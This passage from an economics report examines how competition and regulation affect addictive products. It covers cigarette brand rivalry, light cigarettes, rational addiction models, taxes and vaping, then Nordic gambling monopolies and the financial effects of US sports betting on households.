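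This report tests every case that follows, from cigarettes to AI companions, against these four conditions. The evidence for foresight is how closely people's predictions before use matched what happened to them. For recognition, it is how they judge the product after time away from it. For exit, it is how many of the people who want to leave manage to do so, and for reward, it is whether gentler products won customers. The remedies also differ. A warning can improve foresight, but it does very little for someone who already knows the harm and cannot stop using the product.

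## Cigarettes: rivalry between brands and the measures that reduced smoking

Cigarettes are a long-running example of a mass-market product that changes what its users want. Smokers' bodies adapt to nicotine until going without it is unpleasant, and most smokers start young. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12 per cent did in 2022. Competition between brands changed the cigarette a great deal over that period, but it explains little of the fall in smoking.

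### The filter and tar contest

In the early 1950s, medical studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer. Several cigarette makers reminded smokers of the danger and offered filters as the remedy, even though they would seem to have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

In *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, Calfee (1985) explained why a firm could profit from advertisements that alarmed smokers. Suppose a firm has 5 of every 100 smokers, and an alarming advertisement frightens 2 of its rivals' customers into quitting while bringing 3 others over to the firm. The firm now has 8 customers, and its rivals together have lost 5. The industry as a whole would be better off without such advertisements, but each small firm gains by running them. A firm with 60 of the 100 would have more to lose from smokers quitting and fewer smokers left to win.

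Calfee, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, argued that the agency had repeatedly hindered competition between cigarette brands. Cigarette sales fell in 1953 and 1954, faster than at any time between the Depression and 1985 except when the federal cigarette tax doubled in 1983. Calfee attributes part of the fall to the industry's own advertising. The cancer studies were also widely publicised at the time, so it is hard to tell how many smokers the advertisements drove away.

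In 1955 the FTC published guides that ruled out most health claims. According to CNNMoney's *Joe Camel* (1997), they barred references to the throat and lungs but explicitly allowed advertising about taste and pleasure. Medical experts had begun to argue that less tar, the sticky residue that carries many of the cancer-causing chemicals in smoke, would mean less lung cancer. Between 1957 and 1960 brands competed on safety by advertising lower tar and nicotine, and the sales-weighted average of both fell by more than a third. In 1960 the FTC got all the makers to drop such claims, and the averages fell much more slowly after that.

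Smokers responded to these offers. Time's *Those Cigarette Claims* credited filters with much of the industry's recovery from the slump, and Time later reported that filter cigarettes had grown from under 1 per cent of American sales to more than half within a decade. The reward condition therefore held in the sense that a brand that looked gentler won customers.

It was harder to know whether a cigarette was gentler. Calfee thought the market had produced reliable measures of tar without official help. But five of the ten major brands each claimed to have the best filter, and each had tests to support its claim. Peeler, in *A Historical Overview*, notes that manufacturers were advertising tar figures before any standard test existed. Calfee argues persuasively that rivalry lowered tar quickly and that the FTC slowed the decline. Treating lower tar readings as a proportionate gain in safety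 is less convincing.

### Light cigarettes and compensation

The FTC reversed its policy in the late 1960s and began to encourage competition on tar, using figures from a standard smoking machine. The machine took a two-second puff once a minute from every brand. Cigarette makers could lower the reading by putting tiny holes in the filter, which diluted the smoke with air. They sold many of these cigarettes as "light".

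If a light cigarette delivers half as much nicotine per puff, a smoker who wants a certain amount can take bigger puffs, take more of them, or cover the holes with fingers or lips, unlike the machine. Neal Benowitz and colleagues tested for this in 1983 by measuring cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in the blood of 272 smokers. Cotinine rose with the number of cigarettes smoked but was unrelated to the brand's nicotine rating.

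Jeffrey Harris and colleagues (2004) looked at deaths instead, following more than 900,000 American adults for six years from 1982. People who smoked high-tar unfiltered cigarettes died of lung cancer more often than people who smoked medium-tar filter brands. Smokers of low-tar and very low-tar brands were no less likely to die of it than medium-tar smokers. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the 1950s contest did some good by moving people off high-tar unfiltered cigarettes, but that light cigarettes did not reduce lung cancer deaths further.

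The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) concludes that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health. It also describes how advertising led consumers to see filtered and low-tar cigarettes as safer. A worried smoker who switched to a light brand instead of quitting would have been worse off.

Lung cancer takes decades to appear, so smokers couldn't tell whether a light cigarette was safer by trying it. Economists call such a product a credence good, one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Repeat purchase, which Nelson's argument relies on, gives buyers little protection here. Smokers bought the brands that seemed safer, and makers competed on the tar figures that smokers could see.

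### The broadcast ban of 1971

Congress banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio from 2 January 1971. Since 1967 the broadcasting regulator had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give airtime to messages against smoking. Stations stopped giving most of that airtime once the commercials ended.

Smoking did not fall after the cigarette commercials and the messages against smoking ended. Department of Agriculture figures show cigarettes per adult dropping from about 4,280 in 1967 to about 3,990 in 1970, then rising to about 4,150 by 1973. James Hamilton had estimated in 1972 that the messages cut consumption by more than the commercials raised it, which would explain the pattern. But both ended across the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group, and his estimate depends on separating several trends in a short series.

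The effect on rivalry is clearer. Woodrow Eckard (1991) found that smaller brands and firms had been gaining market share before the ban, but that this stopped afterwards while profit margins rose. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin (1988) found that the ban raised the value of tobacco shares. A plausible reason is business stealing, in which a firm gains by taking customers from rivals rather than creating anything new. If two firms each spend 10 million on commercials that cancel out, neither can safely stop alone, and a ban saves both the money. But Shi Qi (2013) found that advertising spending fell sharply, then passed its old level within five years as the firms learnt to use other media.

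A rule that weakens competition between cigarette brands can still be good if that competition was recruiting new smokers. The 1971 US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising seems to have protected the established brands but done little to reduce recruitment, partly because it still allowed newspaper ads, billboards and sponsorship.

### Rational addiction

None of this shows that smokers are making a mistake. Someone could know that cigarettes are addictive and deadly and still think smoking is worth it. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy modeled such a person, extending the idea of consumption capital that Stigler and Becker had applied to heroin.

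The model starts from a stock of past use. In the version that Gruber and Köszegi (2001) use in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, the stock follows

S_{t+1} = (1 − d)(S_t + a_t),

where a_t is smoking in period t and d is the share of the stock that fades each period. A larger stock has two effects. It makes a further cigarette more valuable, which economists call reinforcement, and it lowers the smoker's wellbeing overall through tolerance and ill health. The rational smoker knows both and counts them in the price of each cigarette.

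As a two-year example, suppose a pack costs 4 and an extra weekly pack this year is worth 10 minus the number already smoked each week. Each weekly pack this year also adds 0.5 to the value of every pack next year and causes 6 worth of health damage next year. A smoker who ignores the future stops at 6 packs a week, where another pack would be worth exactly its price.

A rational smoker stops at 4 packs a week, because the gain from the fourth pack this year equals the loss it causes next year. The gain this year is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. Next year the person will smoke 8 packs a week, so the fourth pack adds 8 × 0.5 = 4 in enjoyment and causes 6 in damage, a net loss of 2.

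If the smoker learns that the price will rise to 5.5 next year, they will plan to smoke only 6 packs then. A stronger habit then adds only 3 to their enjoyment, so the net loss from each pack smoked now grows to 3. They cut back to 3 packs this year, even though this year's price hasn't changed. The model's distinctive prediction is that expected future prices affect smoking today.

| Weekly packs smoked this year | Price stays at 4 next year | Price rises to 5.5 next year |
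|---|---|---|
| Smoker who ignores the future | 6 | 6 |
| Rational smoker | 4 | 3 |
| Smoker with present bias (β = ½) who foresees it | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Becker and Murphy also predicted from the same mechanism that addicts would respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones. In their model, moderate use is unstable when reinforcement is strong, because smoking a little more raises the wish to smoke and smoking a little less lowers it. A small change can therefore lead to heavy use or to none, and the rational way to end a strong addiction is to stop all at once.

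Most early tests found that sales fell when prices were going to be higher the following year. Gruber and Köszegi doubted that smokers could have known about the increases that far ahead, because legislatures had passed only 8 of the 160 increases in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. When Gruber and Köszegi reran the best-known test with separate trends for each state, the result changed sign.

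Their own test used the gap between the day a state passed a tax and the day it took effect. Sales rose in that gap because people stocked up. California passed an increase from 10 to 35 cents a pack in November 1988, and sales jumped from 6.68 packs a head that month to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6. They therefore measured smoking itself with birth records, which covered roughly four million births a year and since 1989 had included how much each mother smoked. A coming tax that would raise the price by 10 per cent cut these women's smoking by about 1.8 per cent before it took effect.

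So at least some smokers look ahead. New mothers aren't typical smokers, though, and *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* found that younger and less educated people behave much more as if the future did not count. As the last row of the table shows, a smoker with present bias also cuts back when a price rise is coming, so forward-looking behaviour doesn't prove that smokers can carry out their own plans.

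### What smokers expect and what they do

Gruber and Köszegi collected the evidence available around 2000 on whether smokers' plans matched what they later did. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. For those smoking more than a pack a day, expectations made almost no difference. Five years later, 72 per cent of those who had expected to continue were still smoking, compared with 74 per cent of those who had expected to stop. These teenagers clearly predicted their own smoking badly, and most smokers begin as teenagers.

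Most smokers still recognized that they would be better off not smoking. Eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. In this respect, cigarettes resemble the variant of the first section's worked example in which the user prefers the alternative but stays anyway.

Exit was the condition that failed most visibly. Of 46 million American smokers in 1993, 38 million had tried to stop, and the average smoker tried every eight and a half months. More than half of serious attempts failed within a week. The rational model can explain the first failed attempt or two as experiments to find out how hard quitting is, but this explanation is less plausible for a tenth attempt. It is even harder to reconcile with the smokers in one study who tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit, because destroying one's own money makes sense only as a way of controlling one's later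 behaviour.

Rivalry between brands offered these people nothing, since every brand they could switch to contained nicotine.

### Why the tax becomes large

The usual economic case for a cigarette tax rests on harm to others. If smokers are rational, they already take the harm to themselves into account, so the government has no reason to correct for it. Gruber (2010), in *Taxing Sin to Modify Behavior and Raise Revenue*, saw little reason on this basis to raise American taxes further unless the costs of second-hand smoke were near the top of existing estimates.

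Present bias changes this. In the two-year example, a smoker whose β is one half counts only half of next year's net loss and smokes about 5.1 packs, although they would have planned in advance to smoke 4. A tax of 1 per pack this year, equal to the half of the loss they ignore, brings them back to 4.

Gruber and Köszegi put real magnitudes into this reasoning. They took the value of a life as $6.4 million, which made a year at the end of a smoker's life worth $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average. Spread over a lifetime of smoking, the loss comes to $30.45 a pack, roughly a hundred times the usual estimates of harm to others. For sophisticated smokers, the best tax is

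t = (1 − β) H × [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + λ)] / [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)λ)],

where H is the $30.45 and λ is how much a larger stock raises current smoking. They set β at 0.9 and δ at 1 for a period of one month, which is a mild bias. The ignored part of the harm is then a tenth of $30.45, or $3.05. With d at 0.6 and λ at 0.7, the fraction is 0.32 / 0.572 = 0.56, and the tax is $1.70. The fraction is below 1 because people who foresee their weakness already smoke less today in order to restrain themselves later, which does part of the government's work.

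Other values of d and λ gave taxes between $0.33 and $2.89. The lowest figures assume that smoking adjusts very slowly after a tax rise, but it adjusted quickly in the data, so Gruber and Köszegi took about a dollar as the minimum. The average state and federal tax at the time was 65 cents.

Because the harm is so large, the same formula still gives a tax of about 50 cents when β is 0.97, meaning that smokers ignore only 3 per cent of the harm. The tax would need to be higher for naive smokers.

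The result depends on smokers actually being biased and on giving priority to their long-run plans. Gruber and Köszegi say their data could not distinguish a biased smoker from a rational one. They do prove that a small tax of this kind makes the smoker better off as judged at every point in the model, including the moment of smoking. But actual smokers are at different stages, and a man of 75 who has smoked since 1965 would pay the tax with few years left to benefit.

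### Measures that reduced smoking

The evidence is strongest for raising prices. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer reviewed studies from high-income countries and found that a 10 per cent price rise typically cuts consumption by about 4 per cent. Most of these studies compare states or countries that raised taxes at different times. For the same price rise, Gruber and Köszegi estimated a fall of about 8 per cent from American sales data and 3.5 per cent from the birth records. Sales data exaggerate the effect when people buy across a border or from smugglers instead.

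Smoke-free laws make smoking less convenient. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz (2002) pooled 26 studies of workplaces that had gone completely smoke-free. The share of staff who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower, and those who still smoked had about 3 fewer cigarettes a day. People who dislike smoke may choose smoke-free employers, which would inflate the figures. Kate Frazer and colleagues reviewed national laws for Cochrane in 2016 and found consistent evidence of fewer heart problems but mixed evidence that fewer people smoked. I therefore count these laws mainly as protection for bystanders.

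The effect of an advertising ban depends on how complete it is. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries from 1970 to 1992 and estimated that a comprehensive ban lowers consumption by more than 6 per cent, while a partial ban has little effect because firms move their spending to marketing it doesn't cover. This is consistent with what happened in the United States after a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in 1971.

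From December 2012, Australia required cigarettes to be sold in drab packs with the brand name in a standard typeface. The smoking rate among Australians aged 14 and over fell by 2.2 percentage points over the next three years. After allowing for tax rises and the existing trend, the government's evaluation attributed 0.55 points of this to the plain packs and the larger health warnings introduced at the same time. The United States has had neither measure, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a delay to graphic warnings, as reported in Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

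Quitting support makes exit easier. Randomised trials show that nicotine patches and gum raise the chance of quitting by 50 to 60 per cent, but from a low base, so most people who use them still fail. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested a commitment device by offering smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11 per cent signed up, but smokers offered the account, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The difference was still there at a surprise test after a year. This suggests that commitment helps the minority of smokers who take it up.

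### Happier smokers and poorer smokers

If cigarette taxes help smokers do what they already wanted to do, the taxes should make them happier. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), using American and Canadian surveys that asked people how happy they were. They couldn't just compare smokers before and after a tax, because the tax changes who smokes, so they used age, education and similar facts to predict how likely each person was to smoke. They then checked whether likely smokers became happier, relative to everyone else, when their state or province raised the tax.

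Higher cigarette taxes were associated with greater happiness in both countries. A higher price can only make a rational smoker worse off, so the finding counts against the Becker and Murphy model and in favour of present bias. But it relies on self-reported happiness in groups of people who resemble smokers, and something else could have made those groups happier when the taxes rose.

The common objection to cigarette taxes is that they fall on the poor, who smoke more and have less money. An extra dollar per pack costs a pack-a-day smoker $365 a year, which is 1.8 per cent of a $20,000 income but under 0.4 per cent of a $100,000 income. In a later paper on who bears cigarette taxes, Gruber and Köszegi replied that this calculation is wrong for people with present bias, because the tax also affects their self-control. The groups that act as if they give the future the least weight also respond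 more to price in the long run, so they gain more of the health benefit.

How far that reply succeeds depends on how many packs people give up. In this example, a pack costs $8, a new tax adds $1, and the harm per pack is still $30.45. If a 10 per cent price rise cuts smoking by 4 per cent, people who used to buy 100 packs now buy 95 and pay $95 in tax. If β is 0.9, they had been ignoring $3.05 of harm per pack, so they gain about $15 by avoiding 5 packs. If β is 0.5, they gain about $76, which is still less than they pay in tax. But some estimates suggest that poor smokers respond two and a half times as strongly. They would then give up 12.5 packs, and with β at 0.5 they would gain about $190 and pay about $88 in tax.

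So the objection is serious for moderately biased smokers who don't cut back much in response to the tax, because the tax leaves anyone who keeps smoking and gets nothing back worse off. Returning the revenue to these smokers, for instance through free treatment, would answer the objection.

### E-cigarettes as a safer rival

The measures described so far are all meant to make cigarettes less attractive. E-cigarettes give smokers an alternative that delivers nicotine without burning tobacco, which removes most of the toxic smoke. Low-tar cigarettes were also supposed to reduce smokers' exposure but didn't. E-cigarettes do reduce it, although their long-term effects are still unknown.

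Peter Hajek and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 886 people at English stop-smoking services to e-cigarettes or to nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. After a year, 18.0 per cent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 per cent of the other group. Later Cochrane reviews, which pool many trials, also found that e-cigarettes work better: roughly 8 to 10 people in 100 quit with them, compared with 6 in 100 with patches or gum. But at the end of Hajek's trial, 80 per cent of the successful quitters in the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9 per cent of those in the other group were still using replacement products, so e-cigarettes helped people give up cigarettes much more than they helped them give up nicotine.

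Vape sellers have no reason to remove the nicotine, because they can attract smokers with a less poisonous product and keep them with the same drug. They can also recruit people who have never smoked. Vaping among American high-school students rose from 1.5 per cent in 2011 to 27.5 per cent in 2019, then fell to 7.8 per cent in 2024. Jessica Buckley, head of Canada's Lung Health Foundation, told The Canadian Press, in *Behind the push to make smoking and vaping illegal for a generation* (2026), that young people who vape are three and a half times as likely to smoke later. Teenagers willing to try one are probably more willing to try the other, which could explain the figure even if vaping doesn't lead to smoking. Smoking among American high-school students kept falling through the vaping boom, to under 2 per cent in 2024. That decline is hard to reconcile with a large gateway effect, though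 it could hide a small one.

Restrictions on vaping show how closely e-cigarettes compete with cigarettes. Minnesota taxed e-cigarettes at 95 per cent of the wholesale price. Henry Saffer and colleagues (2020) compared Minnesota with similar states and estimated that about 32,400 more adult smokers would have quit without the tax. Abigail Friedman (2021) found that after San Francisco banned flavoured tobacco and vapes, the odds of smoking among its high-school students more than doubled relative to other districts. Critics replied that the survey took place before the city began enforcing the ban, so I give that result little weight. The Minnesota study is better evidence, and it suggests that a heavy tax on e-cigarettes, the safer product, protects cigarettes from competition.

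A regulator who cares about both teenagers and existing smokers therefore faces a trade-off. A tax that rises with harm, low on vapes and high on cigarettes, preserves smokers' reason to switch to vaping, but it does less to protect a 15-year-old who would otherwise have used neither.

### Generational bans and nicotine limits in 2026

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in addressing buyers' limited foresight about addiction. Its Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, whatever their age. The reason, according to the NHS guide *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated 2026), is that about 83 per cent of smokers start in their teens, when it is easier to become addicted. The ban excludes vapes, which remain legal for adults.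 Since 29 October 2026, sellers may not supply any vape or nicotine product to under-18s (Department of Health and Social Care, *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes*, 2026).

Adults who smoke legally today lose nothing under this law, so it avoids overruling people who have already formed the habit, but it does bind future adults. In 2050 a shop will be able to sell cigarettes to a 42-year-old but not to a 41-year-old. Bentley (2026) objects in *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes* that such bans undermine adult freedom and ignore the failures of prohibition. The law makes no exception for someone who would have started at 30 with full information. Few smokers start that way, but the freedom objection is strongest for those who would.

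The other objection is that a ban would increase smuggling. A spokesman for Canada's convenience stores told The Canadian Press that illegal products already make up half the national tobacco market. The British government answers that illicit consumption fell by a quarter after it raised the smoking age from 16 to 18 in 2007 and 2008. Neither figure settles the question, since the first comes from an interested party and the second concerns a much milder change. Canada's health minister says the country isn't considering a ban. There is almost no evidence yet on what these laws do, because New Zealand repealed its law in 2024 before the sales ban began, and the Maldives has had a ban in force only since November 2025.

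A nicotine limit would instead make it easier for smokers to quit, by removing most of the nicotine from cigarettes while leaving them on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed one in January 2025, in *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*. It would cap nicotine at 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco, against an average of 17.2 in the leading brands, according to Roll Call's *FDA moves to limit nicotine in cigarettes, some other tobacco* (2025). That is a cut of 96 per cent. With so little nicotine in the tobacco, smokers could not easily compensate as they had with light cigarettes, whose tobacco still contained plenty of nicotine. The FDA also included roll-your-own tobacco and most cigars in the proposal to keep smokers from switching to them.

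The proposed nicotine limit has stalled. FDLI's *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?* explains that the limit is the FDA's strongest available measure because the agency cannot ban cigarettes outright, but that a final rule would need White House support. Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* reported that the FDA left the limit off its list of planned rules in September 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services moved it to the list of completed actions, which also included a menthol ban that the administration had already withdrawn.

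American policy has shifted towards the safer rivals. In May 2026 the FDA issued guidance that lets companies sell some vapes and nicotine pouches before it finishes reviewing them, which surprised its own tobacco staff, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Health groups sued in July, pointing out in *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA* (2026) that these are the two tobacco products young people use most. The guidance may give smokers more alternatives to cigarettes and also give teenagers who have never smoked more ways to start using nicotine.

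## Gambling: state monopolies, open markets and limits on stakes

Gambling comes closest to a direct test of whether competition helps or harms users, because some governments allow more of it between gambling companies than others do. Norway gives two companies the sole right to offer most gambling. Sweden has let private firms compete for online players since 2019, and Finland will do so from July 2027. Most gamblers come to no great harm, but some find it very hard to stop, and psychiatrists put gambling disorder in the same diagnostic category as drug addictions.

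### Norway, Sweden and Finland

A monopoly usually hurts customers because it charges more and sells less. But selling less can help when people buy too much of a product. *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) notes that giving American sports betting to a single firm could bring the amount of betting closer to the best level, if taxes stayed the same. A state that owns the monopoly can also tell it to give up revenue, though the state has a reason not to, since it receives that revenue. Foreign websites also compete with the monopoly, legally or not.

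Problem gambling in Norway rose and then fell under the same state monopoly, so the monopoly alone can't explain either change. In 2019 a University of Bergen survey put the number of problem gamblers at 55,000, a rise of 62 per cent. A trade association of private betting firms took this as proof against the monopoly, according to SBC News' *Norway’s monopoly brought into question as problem gambling rates increase* (2020). By the next survey, in 2022, the number had fallen to 23,000.

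Norway also made other changes between the surveys. It banned advertising by foreign gambling companies in 2021, banks blocked more payments to them, and a national debt register opened in 2019. Ståle Pallesen, who led the research, suggested all three as explanations in Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*. This fits the survey report, *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022* (Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues, 2023), which found that people saw less gambling advertising in every medium than in 2019 and played less on foreign sites.

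Only 26 per cent of the people the researchers contacted replied, though. They classed about 44 of the 7,386 respondents (0.6 per cent) as problem gamblers. Chance alone is unlikely to have halved the figure, but a change in who answers such surveys might have contributed to the fall.

The monopoly's own products aren't harmless either. Norsk Tipping, the state company, runs some of the games most common among Norwegians with gambling problems. Pallesen said that these games might be especially addictive, or that people with problems might play more kinds of games.

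Sweden's 2019 reform offered licences to foreign sites that already served Swedish players. Before then, less than half of play was with firms under Swedish control, according to SBC News (2024). The government set a target of at least 90 per cent for the licensed share. The Swedish Gambling Authority's *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025) estimates that licensed firms had 86 per cent of the competitive market in 2023 and 85 per cent in 2024. SBC News' *Sweden’s channelisation rate falls as black market users cite better incentives* (2026) reports a share of 84 per cent for 2025. This is the average of 89 per cent from a survey of players and 78 per cent from internet traffic, so the true share is quite uncertain.

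The average also covers products with very different channelization rates. SoloAzar's *Gambling authority's latest report highlights ongoing channelization issues in Sweden* gives 92 to 96 per cent for betting, including on horses, but only 72 to 82 per cent for online casino games.

Opening the Swedish market did not lead to rapid growth in licensed gambling. Licensed firms took SEK 28.2 billion from players in 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Swedish gambling revenue rose slightly in 2025*. That is roughly SEK 3,400 per adult and only 4 per cent more than in 2023. In Sweden's public health surveys, about 0.6 per cent of the population had the most serious gambling problems in 2018, with no clear rise by 2021.

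Finland has had a state monopoly too, but its company, Veikkaus, kept slot machines in supermarkets and kiosks long after Norway had removed them. The national health institute estimated that about 3 per cent of Finns had a gambling problem in 2019 and about 4 per cent in 2023. Schröder's *Finland's Gambling Market Reform* explains that private firms will be able to offer betting and online casino games from July 2027, while lotteries, scratchcards and physical slot machines stay with the state. The government wants to reduce harm and draw players back from foreign sites, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *General information on the gambling system reform*.

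These comparisons can't isolate the effect of competition. In Sweden, rivals were already operating before the reform, so it mainly changed which rules they followed. In Norway, the advertising ban, the payment blocks and the pandemic all fell between two surveys. The surveys also use different definitions of gambling problems in different countries. The three countries do show that harm can rise under a monopoly and need not surge in an open market.

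### What gambling firms compete on

The price of a bet is the share of the stake that the firm expects to keep. American sportsbooks, the firms that take sports bets, kept an average of 9 per cent in 2023. Customers resist a price they can see. When the sportsbook DraftKings planned a surcharge to cover New York's high tax, users objected and it dropped the plan.

Most of the price is harder to see, because betting apps show what a winning bet would pay, and few people can work out the firm's cut from that. The cut is hardest to work out for a parlay, a bet that pays only if several things all happen. If a single bet returns 95 cents per dollar on average, a parlay of four such bets on unrelated events returns 0.95⁴, or about 81 cents, so the firm's cut rises from 5 per cent to about 19. In the few American states that publish figures, parlays bring in 60 to 75 per cent of sportsbooks' revenue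 from 25 to 35 per cent of the money staked, according to Stanford University's *Sports Betting’s Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026).

The speed of betting matters as much as the cut. Someone who stakes 10 on a football match before it starts, at a cut of 5 per cent, loses 0.50 on average. In-play betting lets the same person bet on the next goal or corner during the match. If a rival halves the cut but the customer now makes 20 bets of 10, the average loss rises tenfold to 5, even though competition has made each bet cheaper.

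Brown and colleagues cite British data in which the top 5 per cent of sports bettors accounted for 64 per cent of revenue. If a firm's 100 customers lost 10,000 a year between them in those proportions, the top five would lose 1,280 each and the other 95 about 38 each, so one heavy bettor would be worth about 34 light ones. The firm could afford a bonus of several hundred to win a heavy bettor from a rival. A limit that halved its heavy bettors' losses would cost it 3,200 a year, and it would need more than 80 new light customers to make up for it.

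Promotions may select for people who can't stop gambling, although some heavy bettors are rich enthusiasts who can afford it. *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur, 2024) describes earlier research on casino customers in which 8 per cent showed signs of addiction, and these people were more than twice as responsive to promotions as the rest. A firm that sends its offers to whoever responds most will reach them even if it isn't trying to. By contrast, betting sites frequently restrict the stakes of customers who win too often or close their accounts.

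The reward condition therefore fails in this market. A firm that offers a gentler product loses most from the customers who pay it most.

### American household finances after 2018

In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down the law that had kept sports betting illegal in most states. Thirty-nine states have since legalised it, at different times, so researchers can compare households in states that had legalised it with those in states that had not.

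The change was much larger in the United States than in Sweden, because few Americans had bet online before. Goss and Mangrum (2026), in *Sports Betting Across Borders*, estimate that legalisation raised spending at online sportsbooks about tenfold and turned a further 3.1 per cent of the population into active bettors. Their Liberty Street Economics article, *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), shows that the average deposit per bettor has been level since 2022, so the market kept growing mainly because more people joined it. The sportsbooks, which spent $1.2 billion on advertising in 2024, were therefore attracting new bettors and not just taking customers from one another.

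Much of the money bet on sports came out of savings. In *Gambling Away Stability*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) followed the bank and card transactions of 230,171 households across 26 legalisations of sports betting. Households that bet deposited an average of about $180 a quarter with sportsbooks. Net investment in shares and funds fell by about 14 per cent across all households in the legalising states, while spending on lotteries and online poker did not fall. For each dollar deposited, households invested just under a dollar less. This estimate relies on men betting more than women, so anything else that changed men's investing in the same places and years would distort it.

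Financially stretched households were hit harder. Baker and colleagues found that their card debt rose by $368, or 8 per cent, relative to other households. According to a University of Michigan brief (2026), bettors with low savings, past overdrafts and heavier debts spend twice as large a share of their income on sports betting as better-off bettors do.

Taylor and colleagues used spending records for 717,724 gamblers. They compared each group of legalising states with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same trend before legalisation. The share of gamblers who spent at least a tenth of their income on gambling rose about five times as much in the poorest third as in the richest. Part of that gap arises because the same loss is a larger share of a smaller income. Heavy spending also rose more where states legalised online casino games along with sports betting, although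 only Michigan and Connecticut had done so in the period studied. Calls to gambling helplines rose, but the researchers found no effect on suicides.

Estimates of the damage to people's credit differ widely. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, by Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, examined credit reports for about 7 million people. It found that average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after any legalisation and by about 12 points when online betting was added. An earlier draft, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *As States Permitted Online Sports Gambling, Citizens’ Personal Financial Health Suffered*, estimated that bankruptcies rose by 25 to 30 per cent in states with online betting. Because bankruptcy is rare, that is about one extra bankruptcy per 10,000 at-risk adults each quarter.

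Goss and Mangrum found that the median score fell by only about 1 point, which is more believable. If a 12-point average fall came entirely from the 3 per cent of people who took up betting, each of them would have lost nearly 400 points on a scale that runs from 300 to 850. More people bet at some time than in any one quarter, but probably not enough more to make a 12-point fall plausible.

The paper's own estimate of missed payments has a similar problem. The share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.7 per cent. If new bettors accounted for all of this, the share among them rose by 10 points, which is large but possible. In counties just across the border from a legal state, betting rose about 15 per cent as much as it did in legal states, but missed payments rose 58 per cent as much. The same calculation gives a rise of nearly 40 points among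 new bettors in those counties. Either people who drive to another state to bet are in unusually deep trouble, or something besides betting raised missed payments there.

Even so, several teams using different data found that online betting increased debt problems. This is strong evidence of an increase, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

### What bettors expect to lose

Debt alone doesn't show that bettors are making a mistake, just as illness alone doesn't show that smokers are. Brown and colleagues looked for mistakes by comparing what 444 frequent American bettors predicted with what happened, using betting accounts the bettors had linked to the study.

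On average, the bettors expected to break even over the next month but lost 7.5 cents per dollar staked. Those who put most of their money on parlays misjudged their results by about 18 cents per dollar more than those who bet few parlays.

The gamblers remembered their earlier losses and were, if anything, slightly too pessimistic about their past results. They still expected to do better in future, perhaps because they put losses down to bad luck and wins down to skill. Showing them their true record therefore did not reduce the error. This is a serious problem for the idea that customers learn about a product by using it, since these people had been gambling for months and still misjudged the next bet.

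The researchers also measured whether people wanted help to bet less. They offered a bonus of $6 for every $10 by which a person cut their average daily betting over 30 days. Given how much the bettors expected to earn from this bonus, someone with no self-control problem would have valued it at $15.72. The bettors valued it at $17.58, so they were in effect willing to pay $1.86 for the incentive to bet less, or 0.7 cents for each dollar they expected not to stake. Self-control was thus a much smaller problem in this group than optimism about winning. The bettors also predicted quite accurately how much they would bet.

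So the bettors predicted their behaviour well but not their financial results. Twenty per cent said they bet too much, but most saw no reason to change. The sample was 96 per cent male and well educated, with an average household income of $156,000, and it showed fewer signs of problem gambling than weekly bettors in general. The study was not designed to measure severe addiction, where self-control probably matters much more.

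Limits that people set for themselves did little. The researchers required half of the sample to enter a weekly limit in each betting app, though people could avoid any real constraint by entering $9,999,999. The limits they chose would have cut betting by 3 per cent, while their self-control problems implied that they wanted a cut of 7.7 per cent. Many were unsure how much they would want to bet in future and left themselves room to bet more. DraftKings told the Massachusetts regulator that fewer than 5 per cent of its users in the state set limits. A firm is therefore unlikely to win many customers by offering better ones.

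### Removing machines and lowering stakes

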